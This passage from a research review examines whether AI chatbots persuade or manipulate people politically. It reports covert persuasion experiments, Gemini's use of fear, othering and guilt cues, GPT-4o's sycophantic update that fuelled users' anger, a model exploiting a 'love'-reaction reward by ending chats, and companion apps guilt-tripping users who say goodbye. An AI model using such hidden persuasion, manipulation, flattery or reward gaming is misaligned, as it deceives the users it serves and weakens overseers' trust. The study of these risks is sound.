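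The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. There would be fewer openings for most other political subjects. Immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations on the service and abortion for 0.04%. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September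 2026.

The rarity of the arguments explains only part of their weak effect. After adjusting for the users whom the arguments never reached, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users who had more of the persuasive conversations were not more persuaded, and the weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words in sentences naming basic income, against 212 in the open debate. This fits the evidence on information density, because a passing remark has room for few claims.

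A bolder company could tell its chatbot to raise politics more often, or train it to persuade. The chatbot in this experiment also contradicted its users, whereas a demagogue amplifies resentments that listeners already have. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a discreet instruction to a chatbot could not quickly change a country's political opinions, but weaker evidence about a chatbot that tells people they are right.

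### Advertising, canvassing and the other baselines

Political campaigns provide the most realistic human comparison. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. Eight later corrections, published in *Errata*, leave these averages unchanged.

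In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 49 field experiments on real campaigns' mail, phone calls and home visits. Their best estimate is that this contact has zero effect on how people vote in a general election. Contact months before the election often had an immediate effect, but it faded before election day. Campaigns did better when they first ran experiments to find out whom they could persuade. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this approach produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition.

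The table sets these results beside the AI trials and the earlier findings on leaders' cues, populist wording and broadcasts:

| Form of persuasion | Source | System or period | Outcome and unit | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation on a policy | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 19 models, up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 | Agreement, 0–100 scale | 9.4 points |
| AI and human experts on a policy | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Agreement, 0–100 scale | AI about 13 points, debaters 8.3 |
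| AI conversation on a candidate | Lin and colleagues | 2024 US election | Preference of likely Trump voters, 0–100 scale | 3.9 points towards Harris |
| AI conversation on a petition | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Share who signed | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points |
| Covert AI persuasion for eight weeks | Velez and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Index of three questions, standard deviations | 0.034, against 0.36 for one open conversation |
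| Campaign advertisement | Coppock and colleagues | 2016 | Candidate's rating, 1–5 scale | 0.049 points |
| Campaign mail, calls and visits | Kalla and Broockman | US general elections | Vote choice | About zero |
| Leader's cue | Barber and Pope | Trump's position on policies | Republicans' support for a policy | Moved towards his position, liberal or conservative |
| Populist wording, both components | *Populism and Vote Choice* | Survey experiments | Support for a candidate | 4 percentage points |
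| Nazi radio | Adena and colleagues | March 1933 | Share of the national vote | 2.9 percentage points |
| Coughlin's radio programme | Wang | 1936 | Roosevelt's vote share, for a typical difference in reception | 2.4 percentage points lower |

Comparisons are safe only within a single study, such as the one between AI and debaters. AI conversations about policy appear to persuade far more than campaign contact does, but much of that gap comes from what the studies measured. The AI trials measured opinions on policies, without party labels, straight after the conversation, while the campaign studies measured votes for party candidates, often weeks later. Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaign contact does persuade people in ballot measures and primaries, where voters can't rely on a party label. The broadcast figures cover whole electorates, including people who never listened.

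The figures for single AI conversations are also somewhat dated, because the two studies from 2025 used models that companies have since replaced, and none of these trials used the strongest models available in late 2026. The newer models in the debater study were more persuasive than the 2025 average, but they were also all instructed to use facts, the most persuasive strategy tested earlier, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from better models. A better model would also not by itself make people raise politics more often.

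### Does persuasion training select demagogy?

The best-supported way for a chatbot to persuade people on policy questions is to make many checkable claims in a short time, which differs from the usual picture of demagogy. Populist arguments in the British experiment worked mainly on people who already liked the speaker, whereas fact-heavy chatbots are especially good at persuading opponents. In the debater study, 48% of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI.

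The evidence that optimization selects for facts is weaker than the evidence that facts persuade. Picking replies with the reward model added about 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. Unless the claims in those conversations were unusually effective, the rest must have come from something else, possibly clearer writing, better-chosen evidence, alarm or blame. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims and checked their accuracy, but did not report how often the replies attacked groups or exaggerated threats.

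Dense information can also be demagogic, as in Madison Grant's racist tract. A chatbot could make 25 claims about crimes by immigrants in nine minutes, scoring highly for information density while scapegoating a minority. The trials show that the number of claims matters, but a developer checking whether a model is becoming demagogic would also have to look at whom the claims are about.

These trials demonstrate falsehood more clearly than any other component of demagogy. In the debater study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A reward based only on changes in opinion would therefore do little to discourage false claims within a single conversation. Repeated contact might discourage them, since people in Liu and colleagues' quiz who caught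 Claude arguing for a wrong answer trusted it less afterwards. But a quiz-taker who knows the right answer can catch an error much more easily than someone hearing an unfamiliar statistic about housing.

In the basic-income experiment, users of the covertly persuasive chatbot were more likely to say it felt biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations. Their actual use did not measurably fall during the experiment. Velez and colleagues also took 437 opening messages from users and generated two replies to each, one under the covert instruction and one under the open one. A publicly available reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on approval would therefore tend to make a chatbot argue less openly with its users.

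Optimizing for engagement might not discourage a chatbot from attacking people its users already dislike. Velez and colleagues' chatbot annoyed users by arguing against their opinions, and a chatbot that gave them new evidence against their opponents would probably annoy them less. Such a chatbot would change few minds, but the petition experiments suggest that people who already agree are the easiest to persuade to act.

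## How often AI models use fear, blame and hostility to outsiders, and whether it works

The persuasion trials counted a chatbot's claims but not its appeals to fear or attacks on groups. Google DeepMind (2026) counted both in a study of harmful manipulation with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Its model, Gemini 3 Pro, used manipulative tactics in about 9% of its replies on public policy when researchers gave it only a position to argue for, and in about 30% when they told it to manipulate. The extra manipulation did not measurably change more minds.

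### Manipulation and persuasion

Rational persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves, while manipulation bypasses their judgement, for example by frightening them with a danger that doesn't exist. Rational persuasion can also stir emotions, as when a doctor frightens a patient by explaining what smoking does to the lungs. Under Google DeepMind's definitions, an appeal to fear is manipulative only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, and blaming a group is scapegoating only if the speaker lacks sufficient justification.

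Some researchers put more weight on concealment. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) describe manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and persuasion as open advocacy that listeners can judge on its merits. They don't require all manipulation to be hidden, so their definition can still cover demagogues, who are often open about whom they want their followers to hate.

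Google DeepMind looked for eight manipulative cues, which it chose after consulting academics who study manipulation and influence. Two of them match demagogic tactics closely, and three others overlap with them:

| Cue | What the speaker does | Match with demagogic tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Othering and maligning | Divides people into an in-group and an out-group and attributes bad qualities to the out-group, or scapegoats it | Close: hostility to out-groups |
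| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or invents one | Close: exaggerated threat |
| Doubt in one's environment | Undermines trust in other people or in institutions such as the news media | Partial: attacks on a corrupt elite |
| False promises | Offers a reward that is very unlikely to materialize | Partial: falsehood |
| False urgency or scarcity | Claims that time or supply is running out | Partial: exaggerated threat |
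| Appeal to guilt | Makes someone feel they have acted wrongly | None |
| Doubt in one's perception | Makes someone question their own memory or abilities | None |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses someone to follow a group's norms | None, unless the group has an enemy |

The list covers scapegoating and exaggerated threats, which El and Zou did not count when they measured the populism their models learned in training. It has no cue for presenting a leader as the only remedy, and it doesn't cover false statements in general.

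### Three ways to learn about a policy

In the study's public policy section, 3,603 participants each learned about one proposal, such as work requirements for Medicaid in the US, high-speed rail in the UK or cash payments to farmers in India. A computer assigned each of them to one of three conditions. In the first, Gemini had instructions to argue for one side using manipulative cues. In the second, it had the same goal but no instruction to manipulate. In the third, participants read six cards with short arguments for one side and had no contact with an AI.

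Google DeepMind measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one cue. Efficacy is how much more often people changed their beliefs or acted after talking with the model than after reading the cards. A model could easily use cues often and still fail to influence people. The company has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the rules it uses to track dangerous capabilities. The threshold concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, so it depends more on efficacy than on propensity.

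### Does a persuasive goal produce hostility?

Gemini used at least one of eight manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a persuasive goal. Appeals to fear, othering and maligning, and appeals to guilt were the most frequent cues in both conditions. Gemini therefore sometimes used hostility without being told to, but not as its main method of persuasion.

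The researchers used simulated participants to test how Gemini discusses a policy when it has no side to argue for, a condition missing from the experiment on people. In the simulated conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of replies when Gemini's task was to help the participant decide, 22.3% when it had a persuasive goal, and 64.5% when it had instructions to manipulate. Giving Gemini a side to argue for made these cues roughly twelve times as common.

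The same comparison shows a risk in training on simulated audiences. Gemini used cues more than twice as often with simulated participants (22.3%) as with real people (8.8%), which the researchers attribute to differences in how the two groups converse. If the cues had the same advantage in each contest, they would spread about twice as fast from the higher starting share.

These percentages depend on another language model, which read the replies and flagged the cues. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set of mostly borderline cases, its accuracy fell to 57%, and human checkers agreed with only about 70% of its flags. Experts agreed with the model slightly more than with laypeople, but both levels of agreement were close to chance. The gap between 8.8% and 30.3% is too large for such errors to explain easily, but the exact rates are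 uncertain.

Gemini 3 Pro may also be unusually willing to manipulate. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to persuade users of plainly harmful positions. Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time. All three models date from late 2025 and have newer successors. The test measured willingness to argue for something harmful, not willingness to use harmful methods to argue for an ordinary policy, but the difference in results is a good reason not to assume that every company's model would behave like Gemini.

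Even for a single model, the rate of manipulation in one kind of task may be a poor guide to the rate in another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios, ranging from negotiations to office-style tasks, and ranked the models in each setting by how often they manipulated. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order everywhere and 0 no relationship. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling. With only six models, each individual correlation is imprecise, but an average so close to zero is hard to reconcile with the idea that some models are generally more manipulative than others.

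The policies Google DeepMind chose also gave the model few obvious scapegoats. High-speed rail and farm subsidies don't invite attacks on an ethnic minority the way immigration and crime do. A model arguing one side on immigration or crime might use othering more often, or its safety training might make it more careful.

### What the manipulation achieved

Google DeepMind counted an opinion as strengthened if a participant who started neutral or on the side being promoted moved at least halfway to full agreement, and as flipped if a participant who started on the other side crossed the midpoint of the scale. The researchers also invented a petition that participants could sign and an advocacy group to which they could give part of a bonus payment.

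| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion strengthened | 46.8% | 55.1% | 56.2% |
| Opinion flipped | 31.5% | 45.7% | about 49% |
| Agreed to sign the petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Agreed to donate | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |

Both versions of the AI did better than the cards on the first three outcomes, but the differences in donations could be due to chance. The two versions did not differ detectably on any of the four outcomes. Because a computer assigned people to the conditions, this comparison is the study's best evidence on whether manipulation works, and it suggests that most of the AI's advantage came from something other than the cues. In a conversation, the AI can answer objections and give more information than six cards contain.

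However, the comparison can't rule out a moderate benefit from manipulation. The data are compatible with instructions to manipulate having lowered the share of flipped opinions by as much as about 3 percentage points or raised it by as much as almost 10. Even with those instructions, about 70% of Gemini's replies contained no cue, so the experiment compared some manipulation with a little, rather than constant manipulation with none.

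The researchers offered each participant a petition that matched their final opinion, whichever side the AI had promoted. A signature therefore shows that someone was willing to act, but not that the AI had changed their mind.

Instructions to manipulate did help in some other parts of the study. When participants chose between two fictional health supplements, 55% of those who initially preferred the other product switched after talking with the manipulative version, compared with 41% for the version with only a goal and 46% for the cards. In an investment task, the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing choices (49% compared with 42%). Google DeepMind counted cues only in the public policy part of the study, so these gains may not have come from the cues. In the health task, participants found the version with only a goal less knowledgeable and less helpful. The researchers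 suggest that safety rules about medical topics may have made the conversations dull, and that instructions to manipulate might have partly overcome this.

Results also varied by country. Indian participants were more willing than British or American ones to sign and donate in the policy task, but fewer of them strengthened their opinions. An estimate from one country may therefore not apply to another.

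The participants' ratings may matter more than their opinions to a company that trains its models on user approval. In the policy conversations, people rated the manipulative version about as helpful as the other version (4.24 against 4.25 on a five-point scale) and about as enjoyable (4.09 against 4.08), but somewhat less balanced (3.50 against 3.70). A reward based on helpfulness or enjoyment would therefore do little to discourage or encourage this kind of manipulation. Asking users whether an answer was balanced would give a developer a better signal.

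### Fear and blame had opposite correlations

The researchers also found that people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations that used othering and maligning or raised doubts about their environment. No cue was significantly associated with signing or donating.

If these correlations reflected causes, a model trained to change minds would learn to frighten people less but to blame outsiders and discredit the press more. Cues that make a message more persuasive could also cancel out those that make it less persuasive when a model used them all together, which would explain why instructions to manipulate made so little difference overall.

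But the evidence that the cues caused these differences is weak, because the researchers randomized the instruction to manipulate but not the individual cues. Gemini's use of each cue may have depended on the user. If it used frightening arguments only after a user had rejected several calmer ones, fear would appear mostly in conversations with stubborn people and would look ineffective even if it had helped a little. Gemini might also have maligned a group mainly when the user had already complained about it, and such a user might have been easy to persuade anyway. Blame may also have been more common in conversations about policies on which people changed their minds easily.

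Chance is another possible explanation. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, although the researchers left out cues that appeared too rarely. They used a 5% significance level and report no correction for the number of tests. If all 32 correlations were tested and none were real, one or two would still be expected to appear significant.

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) analysed 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. People gave in 32.7% of the conversations that contained an attempt to induce guilt, such as asking whether the listener didn't want to help dying children, and in 56.0% of the others (odds ratio 0.38). After controlling for how positive and interested the listener seemed, the association weakened but did not disappear (odds ratio 0.60). Part of the original difference probably arose because persuaders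 used guilt on people who were already reluctant. Google DeepMind also found guilt unhelpful. In the donation study, none of the 11 broader categories of strategy predicted donations.

How users respond to manipulation also predicts how much their beliefs change. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the 238 participants who talked with a manipulative AI moved further towards its position the more they went along with it (a correlation of 0.28). Participants who more often challenged its intentions changed their beliefs less in either direction, although that correlation was only −0.15. These correlations are also observational, but they make it harder to attribute any change in belief to the AI's wording alone.

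### Manipulative language doesn't predict belief change

Shen and colleagues tested the link between tactics and effect in everyday advice, where people may be less alert than in a political debate. Each of 1,035 people in the US and UK chose a question, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with personal data. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, and then rated the belief again.

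In four of the six conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden goal and cues to use manipulative tactics, and in the other two it had neither. The hidden goal was either harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, or beneficial. The researchers also varied whether GPT-4o knew the user's personality and background.

They then ran automated detectors from earlier research on all the conversations. These were designed to flag manipulation, deception or unethical persuasion, or to rate how persuasive a conversation was. Eight of the nine scores had correlations with the size of the belief change between −0.05 and 0.04, none distinguishable from zero. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. A detector of manipulative language can still help a company find conduct it wants to prevent, but it doesn't measure how far users' beliefs are moving.

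Language models did better when the researchers asked them directly to predict each person's final rating. Their predicted changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual changes, but the predictions were not very accurate. GPT-4o, the best of the four models when they had no personal information, had a typical error of 20 points. Belief changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everyone would have done almost as well. Giving the models the participants' profiles made no consistent difference.

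A weak predictor of persuasiveness can still guide optimization if a developer uses it to pick the best of many replies, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. If manipulative language has little to do with how much people change their views, that process would be unlikely to favor it, and penalizing it would make the model only slightly less persuasive. But a model could then also become much more persuasive without detectors of manipulative language flagging it.

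A hidden goal may be enough to make an AI manipulate people. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues on financial and emotional decisions. An AI with only a covert incentive steered people towards harmful options nearly as well as one that also had explicit psychological strategies. This finding agrees with Google DeepMind's policy results and suggests that the choice of goal matters more than any instruction about tactics.

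### More partisan but more polite

The experiments above gave a model a goal and had it interact with a user. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened when people could use a chatbot to help write their own political comments. It compared millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It placed each comment on a left–right scale by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans had favoured in Congress in 2021.

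After the release, liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' comments more conservative. The average change was enough to move a typical author into the most extreme 30% of their side. Over the same period, comments became less hostile and less toxic, with toxicity falling enough to move a typical comment to about the 20th percentile.

The researchers trace the first change to sycophancy. They couldn't see who had used ChatGPT, so they estimated it from features such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. Comments that looked AI-assisted moved towards the position of the post they answered. This made people more extreme when they replied to their own side and, to a much smaller degree, more moderate when they replied to the other side. The shift towards the extremes occurred mostly among people who had rarely commented before, whose writing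 also showed the clearest signs of AI assistance.

The evidence on politeness is less convincing. Toxicity also fell in comments that appeared to be written by humans, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that more civil norms had spread. But something else may have calmed the forum. ChatGPT was released three weeks after the US midterm elections, when political arguments might have cooled anyway, although several of the researchers' tests count against this explanation. The measure of partisanship may also be flawed, because chatbots write formally and formal comments may contain more of the phrases politicians use in Congress. Some commenters could therefore have sounded more partisan without changing their views.

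The study describes the fall in toxicity and hostility as a decline in affective polarization, but it measured how people wrote, not how they felt. A person can dislike the other party and still ask a chatbot to phrase the criticism politely. Polite writing can also contain scapegoating. Still, the pattern is some evidence that the assistants of that period pushed users' political writing towards agreement more than towards anger. If engagement training strengthened sycophancy, it could amplify this pattern, with people hearing their own side's case more often but in calm language.

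### Would an optimizer use more hostility?

The policy results allow a rough estimate of how quickly training could increase manipulation. Suppose a model conducts 9% of its conversations in the style Gemini used when instructed to manipulate, and the rest in the style it used when given only a goal. A developer compares random pairs of conversations with people who start out opposed and keeps the one that flipped the person's opinion, choosing at random if both or neither did. The manipulative style flipped opinions in 49% of conversations and the other style in 46%, so the manipulative conversation would be kept in about 51.7% of pairs with one of each. After ten rounds of this selection, the manipulative share would be about 12%.

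That is slow, and the real advantage could be zero. For the health results, where the rates were 55% and 41%, the same procedure would raise the share from 9% to about 28%. How much an optimizer uses manipulation could therefore depend heavily on the subject, and a developer who tested only political conversations might miss it.

The average effect of all eight cues could also hide a gain from one of them. Participants in Google DeepMind's study received a mixture of cues, but an optimizer could drop appeals to guilt and keep attacks on outsiders if only the attacks worked. The positive correlation for othering is consistent with such a gain, but in the 15-country experiment on human-written messages, blaming immigrants made people less likely to agree. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments also differed in their audiences and in whom the messages blamed.

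Even if attacking outsiders persuades people, an AI could instead make more checkable claims, a tactic with better experimental support. An AI rewarded for engagement rather than persuasion might be more likely to use hostility, but Google DeepMind's study didn't measure whether people would have talked longer with the manipulative version or come back to it.

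## What deployed chatbots do with political users

OpenAI and Meta have trained live chatbots on users' reactions, so this kind of optimization already happens outside the laboratory. Audits from autumn 2026 found that some chatbots lean towards the user's politics, but the audits measured partisan slant more than attacks on groups. Companion apps show the clearest use of manipulation to hold attention. The operators openly seeking votes are political campaigns, which use AI to text voters.

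### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that agreed with users far too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering people, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

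OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose an answer that endorses a user's mistake scores 0.3 lower than a correction on the main reward but 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, the endorsement scores 0.14 lower overall and training discourages it. If the two rewards have equal weight, it scores 0.10 higher and training encourages it. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

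OpenAI's account establishes that user ratings served as a training reward, but the claim that they contributed to the sycophancy is only OpenAI's judgement. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided to release the model. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. The company admitted in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for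 blocking one.

A chatbot that fuels a user's anger resembles the agitator Lowenthal and Guterman described, who amplified resentments his listeners already had. But OpenAI did not report that the model chose targets for that anger or brought up politics unprompted.

### What companies say they optimize

Three months after the withdrawal, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its goal was not to hold people's attention, but that it does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a form of engagement, though, and someone who has become emotionally dependent on a chatbot also comes back every day.

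OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) is more categorical: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Even if this is true of training, engagement could still influence which models OpenAI releases, because its A/B tests also compare usage patterns. If the company prefers versions that people use more, it is selecting for engagement to some extent. That selection would be much weaker than a training reward, because OpenAI chooses between whole models a few times a year, whereas a reward scores individual replies.

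Advertising strengthens the incentive. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that advertisers can now pay OpenAI per click, which ties revenue to what users do. However, the company's advertising principles bar ads near conversations about politics. While that rule holds, political conversations earn no advertising money directly, so OpenAI has little financial reason to steer people towards them.

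Anthropic has kept ads out of Claude. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even clearly separated ads would create an incentive to maximize how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. Subscriptions create some of the same incentive, because people tend to cancel products they stop using. In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*).

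Meta is the most explicit about engagement. Nie and colleagues describe the models behind its AI characters as "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". They tried predicting several other user reactions, including "love" emoji and written complaints, but found users' behaviour too noisy to serve as the main reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (RLUF, 2025) describes a chatbot trained to win "love" reactions from users. In a live test of three versions, the most heavily optimized one exploited this reward by ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a friendly goodbye. Training for approval can therefore shorten conversations.

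| User signal | Product | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | ChatGPT, April 2025 | Training reward |
| Usage patterns | ChatGPT | Comparing versions before release |
| Return visits | ChatGPT | Measure of usefulness |
| Predicted continuation and thumbs-up | Meta's AI characters | Choosing training examples |
| Predicted "love" reactions | The product in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* | Training reward |

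OpenAI's political rules mostly concern what customers do with its products. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) rules out political ads for this election cycle and commits the company to monitoring its models for political bias. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bars anyone from using OpenAI's services to produce campaign messages at scale, decide which voter should get which message, or run a public campaign chatbot. It allows the model to help draft a speech that a person will deliver, so a demagogue could still use ChatGPT to help write speeches.

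OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, and critics objected (Fortune, 2025). Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer an AI friend, partner or confidant. They make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and ads, all of which benefit from longer use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. In three sets of chat logs, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a goodbye, so an app often has a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

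The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four rounds of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read every reply and found emotional manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon or claimed to need them, and others role-played grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did any of this. The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

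To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a randomly assigned reply. People who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those whose companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The researchers describe the largest increase in engagement as fourteenfold, but the baseline was very small.

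Curiosity explained much of that teaser's effect. With the more coercive replies, anger led people to write more, often to object, but it didn't explain any extra time they spent chatting. Enjoyment explained none of the increases. In 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving.

In a final experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to quit the app and more likely to criticize it to others. A company that optimized only for session length would therefore tend to select these tactics, while one that measured whether users stayed for months might not.

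The audit doesn't show how the apps acquired this behaviour. Developers may have trained the models to prolong sessions or written the tactics into the models' instructions, or the models may have imitated clingy characters from fiction. De Freitas and colleagues think the contrast with Flourish shows that a product's purpose matters. That is plausible, but Flourish is only one app.

These tactics bind the user to the chatbot, as a demagogue binds followers to himself, but they do so by making the chatbot seem needy rather than indispensable. They also have little to do with a demagogue's attacks on enemies. A companion chatbot that told users they couldn't trust their friends and family would be much closer to demagogy, since it would add an enemy and offer itself as the remedy.

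### ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports the most realistic audit so far of a chatbot's political answers. Most audits send questions to a model through a developer's interface, which leaves out what the product remembers about its user. The Princeton researchers instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They ran the audit through those users' accounts from 31 October to 3 November.

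A browser extension asked ChatGPT each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI models from different companies, which were not told which answers had used memory, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Asking twice in each setting let the researchers subtract the ordinary variation between answers to the same question.

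With memory on, answers moved towards the user's side by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The shift came mainly from what the answers emphasized, and the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory caused them.

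Some answers changed more than the average. For a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy, ChatGPT gave a neutral answer with memory off but recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on. The second answer scored −3.

A small slant towards the user could come from relevance rather than from training on approval. If ChatGPT remembers that someone worries about drug prices, an answer that focuses on drug prices may favour one party. The researchers warn that their results are preliminary and that the numbers may change. The raters were language models, which may share blind spots about what counts as neutral.

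However, McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. Both findings can be true because the Princeton rate covers only one product and one set of questions. Adam Berinsky and colleagues at MIT are also studying how chatbots answer voters, and they told the New York Times it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias (Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

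Chatbots also do reasonably well against foreign propaganda. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time.

### Six systems and users with known politics

The Princeton audit used fairly neutral questions and left ChatGPT to infer who was asking. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested what happens when users reveal their politics and demand an opinion. Across 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers, a scripted user disclosed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked about an issue, and then pressed twice for a direct answer.

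Timoneda uses "engagement" to mean whether a system takes a position, not how much people use it. A balanced answer that takes no side therefore counts as a refusal.

On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position with every user and mirrored that user's view. Google's Gemma, a separate model family from the Gemini models in Google's consumer app, took no position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users, without adopting their views, and almost never with anyone else. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

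All six chatbots agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their restraint on abortion seems to reflect how developers built them, not an inability to mirror users. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six took the same position whoever was asking. Grok was the most accommodating to climate sceptics, and it carried this over to gun control, which the user had not mentioned before.

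GPT's mirroring of users' views on abortion looks much stronger than the slight slant in the Princeton audit, probably mostly because the conversations were different. Users in Timoneda's study stated their views and kept pressing for an opinion, while those in the Princeton audit asked where candidates stood or what tariffs had done. The two studies may also have tested different versions of OpenAI's models. Together they suggest that a chatbot can be nearly neutral with people who want information and still side with those who want it to share their views.

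This isn't evidence of demagogy, though, because Timoneda's main measures record a system's position and not its hostility to people who disagree.

### A partisan direction inside a model

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked inside a language model for the information that would let it tailor political answers. The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is one of the two that El and Zou trained and is not a live product. It processes text in 32 successive layers, each of which represents the text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam fed it 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and trained a simple classifier on the resulting numbers to tell the parties apart.

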